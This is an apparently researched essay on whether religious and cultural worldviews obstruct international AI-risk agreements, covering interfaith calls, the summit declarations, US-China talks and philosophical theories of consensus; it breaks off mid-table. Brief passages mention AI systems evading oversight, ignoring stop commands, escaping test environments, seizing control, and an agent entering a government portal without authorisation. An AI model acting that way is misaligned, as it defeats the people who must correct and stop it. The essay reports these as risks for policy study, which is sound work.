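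The Vatican and the Japanese co-organiser, Religions for Peace Japan, listed different religions in their announcements. The Vatican's version names Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith as examples of the Eastern religions present. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) omits Zoroastrianism and adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) also mentions Shinto and Sikh groups among the signatories. In a message quoted in USCCB's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024), Pope Francis asked participants to show the world that they were united in wanting to protect human dignity.

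The *Rome Call* sets out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It has long passages on education and on protecting weak and poor people. It doesn't mention catastrophe, extinction or machines that escape control. Its closest provision is a requirement that somebody always take responsibility for what a machine does.

Its account of machines is more surprising, given who signed. The drafters wanted technological progress to "grant man his centrality", and wrote that machines may behave like rational actors but "are in no way human". If Buddhist or Shinto teaching made people unwilling to rank humans above machines, the Asian leaders should have found these lines hard to accept. The drafters did place nature beside human beings at the center of innovation, which may have made the text easier to accept. But the Asian leaders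 could only sign or decline, because others had finished the document four years earlier. Some may have signed for the sake of peace or good relations and paid little attention to its view of machines.

The Vatican's announcement exaggerates when it calls the *Rome Call* "representative of most people on the planet" on the grounds that 85 per cent of people identify with a religion. A Shinto leader can't commit everyone who visits a shrine to the document, and most of those visitors have probably never heard of it.

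The organisers wrote a second, much darker text for the occasion. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal* (2024) warns of a growing danger of nuclear war, of weapons that attack without human judgment, and of a day when AI decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It describes an atomic bomb as the leading-edge technology of its time. The organisers fear that people will cause a catastrophe by handing a decision to a machine, and they know from Hiroshima what it would look like. They base the appeal on the Golden Rule, in the negative form that Confucius taught: "what you do not want done to yourself, do not do to others".

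Two years later, a meeting at the Vatican again addressed nuclear weapons and AI together. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) states that scientific progress had never before created "such profound risks to our common future". The participants met on Church property, but their authority came from science and peace work, so this was not an interfaith declaration. Benanti connects the religious and scientific efforts more directly. InDepthNews' *Religious Leaders, Academic Experts and Tech Leaders Discuss AI Ethics for Peace* reports that he presented an addendum on generative AI at Hiroshima. Fifteen months later, he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The published lists of prominent signatories name no Buddhist, Hindu or Shinto leader who did the same.

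### Words that people would sign

The idea that people must remain in charge has spread most widely. Scientists express it as control, and the clergy at Hiroshima as responsibility and human judgment. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders also used it, warning that automated research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it, according to Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The idea also has support across party lines in the United States. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* cites a poll in which 89 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 per cent of Trump's preferred a vision of AI in which humans stay in charge. That vision also included privacy and the protection of children, which few voters would oppose, so the poll can't show how much of the support came from the promise of human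 control.

The phrase appeals to people partly because it doesn't specify which humans would be in charge. A Chinese official may take it to mean the Party, an American executive may think of the company, and a friar may think of the conscience of the person at the computer.

Chinese scientists have signed statements that use the words "extinction" and "existential", but the texts that Asian religious leaders signed contain neither word. Nobody seems to have asked those leaders to sign a text that contained them, so it would be wrong to say that they rejected the words. Misuse is easier to agree on. In a declaration published by the Elders in March 2026, a group of AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of state used the word "catastrophic" only for biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

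The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not estimate the probability of catastrophe. Bengio and a sceptical colleague might estimate it very differently and still agree that a system that ignores a command to stop should be taken out of use. They would have had to settle on one estimate to include a figure.

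## Negotiations between governments, 2023 to 2026

Unlike scientists, who can choose their co-signatories, governments have to negotiate with whoever holds power elsewhere. Since 2023 they have discussed severe AI risk at summits, at the United Nations and in talks between the United States and China. If differences in worldview hinder agreement, at least one government would probably have refused a text because of how it described machines or the future.

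### Four summits

The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, with a declaration on the most capable AI models. The signatories attributed part of the danger to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to the technical argument about loss of control. Later hosts broadened the agenda and invited more participants.

| Summit | Treatment of severe risk | Who signed | Who did not |
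|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India, Japan, Kenya and Saudi Arabia | No country that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | "severe" risks, including systems that evade human oversight and help with chemical or biological weapons | 27 countries and the EU, including India, Japan, Indonesia and Nigeria | China |
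| Paris, February 2025 | No passage on catastrophe or loss of control | About 60 countries, including China, India and Japan | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A general call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | None of the leading AI powers |

China's decision in Seoul, the only one that looks at first like an Eastern refusal of a Western fear, was more likely a way to keep its distance from a process led by American allies than a sign that it didn't believe in the danger. China had accepted the word "catastrophic" six months before Seoul, and four months after it China's own technical committee described AI that might try to seize control. The Chinese company Zhipu also signed a separate set of safety commitments in Seoul, alongside American developers.

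In Paris, the United States and Britain declined a text that China, India and Japan accepted, the reverse of the expected pattern. Their reasons differed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, so Britain's stated objection was partly that the text was too weak. Some critics suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, which the government denied.

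India and Japan signed all four texts. Hindu or Shinto ideas did not visibly make their officials reluctant to acknowledge severe risk at Bletchley or Seoul.

The wording on catastrophe disappeared as more countries joined, but France dropped it first, at a summit where President Macron was promoting his country to AI investors. India then made economic development the theme of its own summit. A wish for data centres and growth explains both choices, so neither is strong evidence for the subtler version of the cultural claim, that non-Western governments influenced the agenda without refusing anything. The New Delhi declaration attracted the most signatures partly because it committed its signatories to so little.

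Support for military AI agreements has not followed cultural lines either. At a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for the military use of AI. The United States and China both declined. They have very different religious histories, but they are the two countries with the most to lose from limits on AI weapons.

### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

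In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both resolutions were non-binding and excluded military uses.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026, has similar limits. The UN General Assembly confined the Dialogue to non-military AI and asked the two co-chairs to write a summary, so governments did not have to negotiate a common estimate of the danger. The agenda covered safety alongside human rights, open-source software and gaps in capacity. In the earlier consultations, governments had favored capacity-building over safety, which divided them from outside experts more clearly than it divided East from West.

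The United States objects to international bodies governing AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by such bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later he condemned "a globalist scheme of control". Stan reports that the United States had also asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

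The compact would test the third link in the chain better than any of the four summits. The G20 includes India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Japan and South Africa as well as the United States and China, and a duty to disclose incidents would place a burden on its members. The compact is only a proposal so far, and there is already an American objection on record.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were poorly matched, and the meeting produced no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

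Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting, which makes it the clearest agreement in the record. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. Neither Biden nor Xi had to accept a theory of what machines are, and neither side gave up anything it was known to want, since each would be a likely victim if the other's machine launched a missile by mistake.

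The official talks did not resume until after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries had agreed to hold a new round but had announced few details. Concern had grown in both capitals after Anthropic's April release of Mythos, a model that showed unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

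Observers judged the summit differently. Fudan University (2026) thought it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals and said strategic competition was unchanged. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

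Each side also distrusted the other's reasons for talking. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience that dialogue was "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities. She called this self-preservation. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was winning, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. If American officials value the talks as a source of intelligence, Chinese officials have a reason to say little in them.

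### Washington and Shenzhen

Economic officials prepared the September agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered the subject in one sentence at the end of a report on trade.

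Four days later Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries could compete over AI but had even more reason to cooperate, and should not be on guard against each other. According to the Chinese-language readout, Xi also asked for joint efforts against misuse and for AI to be "people-centred" and directed "towards good", and Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity. The phrase "towards good", which may echo Mencius, is the closest either government's account of the talks comes to a traditional idea, and there is no record of it causing difficulty.

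The leaders then agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists AI alongside trade, Iran, drugs and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

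In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be the most practical step either government has mentioned towards a shared risk assessment.

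Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent calling this "very important" and saying that competition over AI would not affect it.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official English account, mentions no such agreement. On AI, it reports only Xi's statement that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The longer Chinese-language account does not mention military decisions either. It reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on "agricultural products, energy and superintelligence", which treats AI as another area for business.

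| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concern about China's misuse of AI | Objected to American technology restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and an incident channel |
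| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

Bessent may have been right despite China's silence, since Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include weapons and governments often leave things out of readouts. But a commitment that only one party has described is much weaker than the one from Lima, which both published. The terms for the technology caused less trouble. The Chinese-language account of Shenzhen keeps each leader's own word, "artificial intelligence" for Xi and "superintelligence" for Trump.

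Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. Both September texts included a promise of another exchange on AI in November, but neither Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting records one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

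### What the agreements leave undefined

The September texts contain only a few sentences on AI. They do not define an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That would still leave much room for disagreement over which incidents qualify, because China's minister of state security counts a convincing fake video of a leader as a security threat, and American officials might not.

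In June 2026, an agent from OpenAI, an American developer, entered an Australian government portal. The case is a useful test of the published terms, which leave unclear whether the United States should have told China about an incident affecting a third country.

The texts also do not name the office that would answer a call. Treasury has led for the United States, but a finance ministry is an odd choice to handle a model that has escaped its test environment or a drone that has crossed a border. The staff would need enough technical knowledge to understand the message and enough authority to wake a president. The governments have not published how quickly they must report, whether the duty covers private companies, or whether a country that reports its own accident can expect the other not to exploit it.

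Bessent described the military commitment in three ways, and they differ in scope:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the attack satisfies the third version because a person started it. It arguably breaks the first, because no person was involved in choosing whom to kill. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that the leaders promised over nuclear weapons, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation every ten seconds is involved but may not be deciding anything.

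These gaps matter more than the difference between "AI" and "SI". If their governments wanted to, lawyers and engineers could fill most of them without discussing cosmology.

### The explanation by interests

The main alternative to the cultural explanation is that governments agree when it suits them. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, says that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together."

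A simple calculation shows why. Suppose two countries promise to hold back a dangerous kind of AI. A country that considers only its own gains and losses will keep the promise if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *A*

Here *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe if both countries keep the promise, *p*₁ is the probability if this country breaks it, *L* is how bad the country thinks a catastrophe would be, and *A* is what it would gain by racing ahead while the other held back. Suppose breaking the promise raises the probability from 2 to 5 per cent. A government that thinks *L* is 100 times *A* expects to lose three times what it would gain, so it keeps the promise. A government that thinks *L* is 20 times *A* expects to lose only 0.6 times what it would gain, so it breaks the promise.

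The two governments could agree on *p*₀ and *p*₁ and still fail to reach a lasting agreement, because a shared risk assessment would not settle how much each country wants to win. Trump has been open about wanting to win, telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Companies face the same pressure. When Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown that month, he warned that Chinese developers might pull ahead.

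US export controls make it harder to argue for restraint in Beijing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. American officials see this as protection, but a Chinese official may reasonably see a country that asks for cooperation on safety while trying to keep its partner behind. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen as saying that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that small successes in farm trade might build trust.

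Compliance would also be hard to verify. If a country could cheat without being caught, its rival would have to assume that it might, and could decide to race even if it had intended to keep its own promise. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could in principle monitor. But finished models are easy to copy and hide, and an inspector who examined one closely enough to test it might also learn how to build it. The promise about military decisions would be even harder to check, because a drone looks much the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target.

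Most governments are not in the AI race and have more to gain by asking for computing power, training and a vote. Development and sovereignty therefore explain much of what poorer countries have sought at the UN. Sovereignty also explains the American refusals there, although the United States wants to protect its freedom of action, while poorer countries want a share in decisions.

This explanation fits both the agreements and the failures. Governments have reached agreements on nuclear launch decisions and a communication channel for incidents, but not on limits to what their laboratories may build. In the two areas where they agreed, both sides gain from preventing accidents and neither has to fall behind.

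### Which obstacles concern worldview?

| Recorded obstacle | Where it appears | Does it concern worldview? |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched delegations | Geneva, 2024 | No |
| Export controls on chips | Geneva, 2024; Shenzhen, 2026 | No |
| Fear of losing the race | Trump's remarks in September 2026 | Only if beliefs about the future explain the prize |
| Suspicion of the other side's motives | Before the September 2026 summit | No |
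| Objections to global governance | The UN and the US-China dialogue | Partly, as a political belief about authority |
| Too little on national security | Britain in Paris | No |
| Capacity-building ahead of safety | UN consultations, 2026 | No clear sign of it |
| Disbelief in a threat to humanity | Trump's public remarks | Partly, as a disagreement about the danger |

The last row is the closest example of the third link in the chain, a party that does not believe in the harm. That party is the American president, not an official from a country with a Buddhist or Hindu heritage. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so his disbelief may well have limited what the United States would accept, but it did not prevent the dialogue or the incident channel.

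No government in these cases is on record as refusing a text because it found extinction a foreign idea, thought that worlds begin again, or believed that machines have spirits. Public statements are imperfect evidence, since many of the talks were private and diplomats may give a respectable reason instead of the real one. Still, Chinese officials complained openly about chips, and American officials about global governance. A philosophical objection would have offended fewer people, so they had little reason to hide one.

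### Do worldviews shape interests?

Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that states' interests themselves depend on ideas about who they are and who their friends are, as the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in the 1990s. In his best-known example, 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the United States regards only Britain as a friend.

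The reply is partly persuasive here, because *L* and *A* in the calculation above are value judgments. Someone who counts trillions of future lives will set *L* far higher than someone who counts only the living. A Confucian who thinks it terrible to leave the ancestors without descendants might also set it far higher. *A* is large for anyone who believes that AI will produce one final winner. That belief is apocalyptic in form, and it makes restraint look foolish. A government that expected AI to spread gradually, like electricity, would see less to gain from cheating.

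But the reply supports the claim about civilisations only if these judgments come from old traditions, and American policy changed too fast for that. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, refused in Paris under Trump, and signed in New Delhi a year later under the same president. An election and a weaker text explain those changes, while the country's religious heritage stayed much the same. Party ideology is also a kind of worldview, and it probably affected how the government saw its interests, but Americans are divided over it, so it doesn't support a claim about their civilisation as a whole.

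A case in which a government gave up something it wanted because of a belief about machines or the future would help distinguish the two explanations. Examples would be India refusing to discuss extinction even when offered computing power in return, or Japan opposing a shutdown rule because it considered switching off a machine a kind of killing. There is no known case of this in the summits or the US-China talks, but they offered few chances for one because governments have mostly negotiated over texts that required very little of them.

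## Agreement without a shared worldview: theory and two earlier cases

Differences in worldview have done little to hinder the modest AI agreements governments have attempted so far, but they might matter more in a demanding one. Several thinkers have argued that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Two earlier efforts to reach agreement, on human rights and nuclear weapons, let readers compare these theories with what governments did.

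### Three theories of agreement

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy could stay stable when its citizens hold religions and philosophies they will never reconcile. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) answers that citizens can support the same principles of justice from within different doctrines. In his example, one citizen supports toleration because their religion holds that faith has to be free, another supports it on the basis of a general moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and a third thinks the political values are reason enough.

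An overlapping consensus has to meet three conditions. Its principles must be moral, people must support them for moral reasons, and each group must keep supporting them even if it becomes strong enough to ignore the others. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants failed the last condition. Both thought a ruler should suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only while neither could win. Rawls calls such an arrangement a *modus vivendi*, and his typical example is a treaty between two states with opposed interests.

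By that standard, the current understandings between the United States and China on AI look like a modus vivendi. Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could grow into a consensus as people saw the benefits of cooperation, because most people hold their doctrines loosely enough to adjust them. But he expected this to take generations, and AI developers may move too fast to leave that much time.

The theory is also hard to apply to governments because Rawls builds his principles from ideas already present in the public culture of a constitutional democracy, and the United States, China and Saudi Arabia share no such culture. He calls agreement on principles "worthless" unless people share rules for assessing evidence, and he would limit these to common sense and uncontroversial science. Estimates of how likely people are to lose control of AI would not qualify, because scientists dispute them.

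Cass Sunstein's account requires less agreement. In a 1995 article, he pointed out that people often agree on a result and a modest reason for it while disagreeing about the underlying theory. People who want to protect an endangered species for its own sake, because God made it, or because it might yield a medicine can all vote for the same law. Leaving the theory unstated saves time and lets people who lose an argument keep their deepest beliefs. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein distinguishes agreement on abstract wording, such as "freedom of speech", which helps people adopt a constitution, from agreement on particular practices, which helps them live under it.

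Agreements that leave each side's reasons unstated are weakest when something new happens. People who protected a species for different reasons may disagree about whether to save a laboratory copy of it, and the law they passed won't settle the question. AI developers produce new cases every few months. Silence about reasons can also protect a bad practice, because nobody has to defend it.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied Rawls's idea to whole civilisations. He wrote *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996) for a workshop in Bangkok, when Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and others were criticising human rights as too individualistic. He hoped that people would agree on norms of conduct, disagree about why the norms were right, and be content with that.

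Taylor separates the Western idea of a right into a legal form and a philosophy that gives great importance to the individual. Under the legal form, someone with "a right to life" can in principle waive it and help enforce it, which a rule that killing is wrong would not let them do. A country could adopt either part without the other, though he suspected that both would need to change.

Even so, neutral words are hard to find. The political scientist Jack Donnelly proposed "human dignity" as the universal value, but the Japanese lawyer Yasuaki Onuma replied that "dignity" belonged to the same Western tradition. He preferred "the pursuit of spiritual as well as material well-being", which Taylor thought might be too vague. Taylor believed that people might never find a neutral name for the value, and that they didn't need one as long as they agreed on how to behave.

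Taylor's approach helps less where a tradition rejects the norm itself. Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), a report on the workshop, gives gender equality as an example. Taylor advised campaigners not to present it as a radical break with the past. Another participant, Donald Emmerson, objected that authoritarian states leave little room for an unforced consensus to form. His objection matters for AI agreements because the Chinese government's signature shows what the government accepts, but not what Chinese Confucians or Buddhists would accept after a free debate.

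### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The United Nations commission that drafted the Declaration began work in 1947 under Eleanor Roosevelt. Roth (2023), in *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, describes these two commission members as the Declaration's philosophers. Malik was a Lebanese Christian, and Chang was a Chinese diplomat who had studied with the American pragmatist John Dewey.

*Charles Malik, his idea of 'reason' and the formula 'being endowed'* quotes an early version of Article 1 by the French jurist René Cassin, which based freedom on the idea that all men are "members of one family". Chang wanted to add *ren*, the central Confucian virtue, often translated as "benevolence". The Chinese character combines the signs for "person" and "two", and Chang explained it as "two-man-mindedness", according to the University of Oxford's *Chinese have no concept of human rights*. He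 thought rights came from people's capacity to feel for one another, and he opposed the Christian language of rights given by a creator. The drafters turned his suggestion into "conscience", which lost much of the meaning because a person can have a conscience alone.

The dispute over religion was sharpest in October 1948, in a committee of the General Assembly. The draft described people as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and Brazil wanted to add that they were "created in the image and likeness of God". According to the minutes (United Nations, 1948), Belgium's delegate warned that "by nature" was ambiguous and could lead to long philosophical arguments. Chang told the committee that China had its own ideals, such as good manners and consideration for others, but that he would not ask to include them. He hoped his colleagues would show the same restraint about metaphysics.

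Brazil withdrew its amendment, and the committee deleted "by nature" by 26 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions, according to National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights*. Chang had pointed out that believers could still find God in the remaining text. The word "endowed" suggests a giver, whom the drafters left unnamed.

A famous remark by the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain seems to describe the same solution. In 1949 he wrote that someone at a UNESCO meeting had been astonished to see champions of violently opposed ideologies agree on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". People often misapply this remark to the diplomats who wrote the Declaration, who discussed their reasons at length and then left them out of the text. Maritain expected the real arguments to begin when people had to rank the rights.

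His remark introduced a book of replies to a UNESCO survey of thinkers. Some later scholars took the book as proof that every culture already contained the principles of human rights, but Goodale rejects that reading in *Letters to the Contrary*. The UNESCO book contained 30 replies, and Goodale found another 22 in the archives, along with letters from people who had refused to take part. One refusal came from a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits doubted that one declaration could fit all cultures, in a statement that the American Anthropological Association published in 1947. Spickard (1999) traces the core concepts to the West and finds that there were cultural disputes from the start.

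Many peoples had no say in the Declaration. The United Nations had 58 members in 1948, and most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule. Only four African countries were members, including South Africa, which was governed by its white minority. Even Chang represented a government that lost mainland China to the Communists a year later. After independence, many new states cited the Declaration in their constitutions, and African governments referred to it in their 1981 human rights charter. Their acceptance of a text they did not write is good evidence that its wording was acceptable beyond the countries that drafted it, but it doesn't make up for their absence.

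The General Assembly adopted the Declaration in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. Saudi Arabia abstained partly because it objected on religious grounds to the right to change one's religion, but its objection did not stop the Declaration from passing. Pakistan's foreign minister defended the same right by citing the Qur'an. Nobody has recorded an objection of this sort in the AI talks.

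South Africa also abstained. Its delegate had questioned the mention of dignity in Article 1, calling it a deeper and broader concept than a right. The point is philosophically respectable, but his government had just come to power promising apartheid.

The Declaration was not a treaty, so governments could support it without accepting a court's interpretation of it. They did not finish the two binding covenants until 1966. China signed the covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, and the United States has not ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, which it signed in 1977. Leaving out the reasons for the rights helped governments agree on a list, but it did much less to make them accept duties that others could enforce.

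### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because rival states had to judge the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened while trying not to fall behind. In March 1954, shortly after an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout across the Pacific, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, warned that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. His colleagues objected because, under party doctrine, such a war would destroy capitalism but socialism would survive. Within weeks Malenkov returned to the official line, and his rivals used the episode against him when they removed him as premier in 1955. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, had meanwhile written an article with colleagues warning that a nuclear war could end life on Earth, but the leadership did not publish it.

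This episode supports the cultural explanation, because a doctrine about where history was heading made it dangerous for a head of government to repeat in public what his own physicists believed. But the power struggle mattered too. Malenkov's main rival, Nikita Khrushchev, adopted a similar view once he was in charge, and announced in 1956 that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. He remained a Marxist but revised the part of the doctrine that had become hard to believe.

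Mao Zedong took the opposite position at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957. He said that a nuclear war might kill a third or even half of the world's 2.7 billion people, but that imperialism would be gone and the survivors would become socialist. Two years earlier he had told a Finnish diplomat that even if American bombs blew up the Earth, it would hardly matter to the universe as a whole.

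Mao's circumstances could explain that last remark without any appeal to an ancient Chinese calm about the end of the world. He was leading a country that had no bomb and faced American nuclear threats, so he had good reason to sound unafraid. The American strategist Herman Kahn also argued, in 1960, that his country could recover from a nuclear war that killed tens of millions of its people. Although Mao and Kahn had almost nothing in common, both expected a society to survive such a war. Malenkov, who shared Mao's official doctrine, gave the opposite assessment.

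In August 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered no more than three. China refused to sign, calling the treaty a fraud that protected other countries' nuclear monopoly, and tested its first bomb in 1964. France also refused. Both countries were still developing their nuclear weapons, which explains their refusals better than anything in Chinese or French thought.

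China had also condemned the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, because it allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to other members. It joined in March 1992, a few months before France. China was one of the five, so joining placed few limits on it. It also wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and had an interest in keeping the bomb from its neighbours. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied China's arms control policy in this period, found more evidence that China had adapted to circumstances than that its beliefs had changed.

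The order of events differed between the two countries. Soviet leaders had become more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war before they signed the test ban. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without publicly disowning what Mao had said, and only later, in January 2022, joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in stating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed in 1985. No party had to give up its view of history or of humanity's place in the universe. The belief that changed in Moscow was a narrower one about what the weapons would do.

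That narrower kind of agreement will be harder to reach on AI. Everyone could see photographs of Hiroshima, and scientists in any country could measure fallout, but the evidence about loss of control comes mostly from tests that companies run on their own models.

### Three papers on AI

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, apply all three theories to AI. The team, from Cambridge and Beijing, included Zeng Yi. They argue that people often underestimate how much of the mistrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding rather than deep disagreement. China's social credit system, for example, is a collection of separate schemes, but many Westerners believe it gives each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens a single score. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending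 on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Chinese observers often treat the United States as if it were the whole West.

They recommend translating key documents, exchanging researchers and starting with outcomes that everyone wants to avoid, since all cultures value safety. This is sensible, but clearing up a misunderstanding can also reveal a real conflict. For example, a Chinese official may trust Washington less after fully understanding American chip controls.

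One of their examples also supports less than they suggest. They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that would have been impossible if countries first had to settle their ethical differences. In 2017, 122 states voted for it, so countries with different philosophies can evidently agree on a ban. But none of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty does not bind them.

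The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that norms with many different justifications may become too "thin" to require anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that such norms can be stronger because they rest on several foundations. This reply works for a norm with definite content, such as a ban on killing prisoners, but not for the principle that AI should be good, which every tradition can support without anyone having to do anything differently.

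Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, use Sunstein's idea to settle a dispute among AI policy researchers, some of whom worry about present harms and others about long-term ones. They think the two groups can work together on particular policies while keeping their different outlooks. In their summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they add that the disagreements don't divide neatly into those two camps. Both groups would have reason to support stopping an AI system that ignores its operators, since such a system could harm a hospital patient today or a whole country later. But these researchers argue in the same journals and mostly want AI to be safer. Rival governments also want to beat each other, so success among researchers would be only weak evidence that the method works between states.

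Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020) gives the strongest warning against deferring too much to culture. It describes how a government can avoid an ethical demand by claiming either that its culture lacks the value in question, such as privacy, or that its culture has a conflicting value, such as a belief in state intervention. A company could use the same excuses to resist safeguards against loss of control by calling an off switch a Western obsession that violates harmony between people and machines.

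The excuse can be hard to tell from a sincere objection. It helps to ask who benefits from the objection, and whether people in the same tradition who would bear the harm agree with it. South Africa's delegate, for example, did not speak for the black South Africans whose dignity was at stake.

### One statement for four readers

A short statement on loss of control might look like this:

1. An AI system may act in ways that the people responsible for it did not intend and cannot correct or stop.
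2. If the system is capable enough, it could kill a very large number of people and other living beings, and do damage that people could never repair.
3. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but it is likely enough to require precautions now.
4. The people who build and run an AI system must be able to stop it, and remain responsible for what it does.

The readers below are invented, and each represents only one strand of a varied tradition.

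| Reader | A reason to accept the statement | Wording that might have lost this reader |
|---|---|---|
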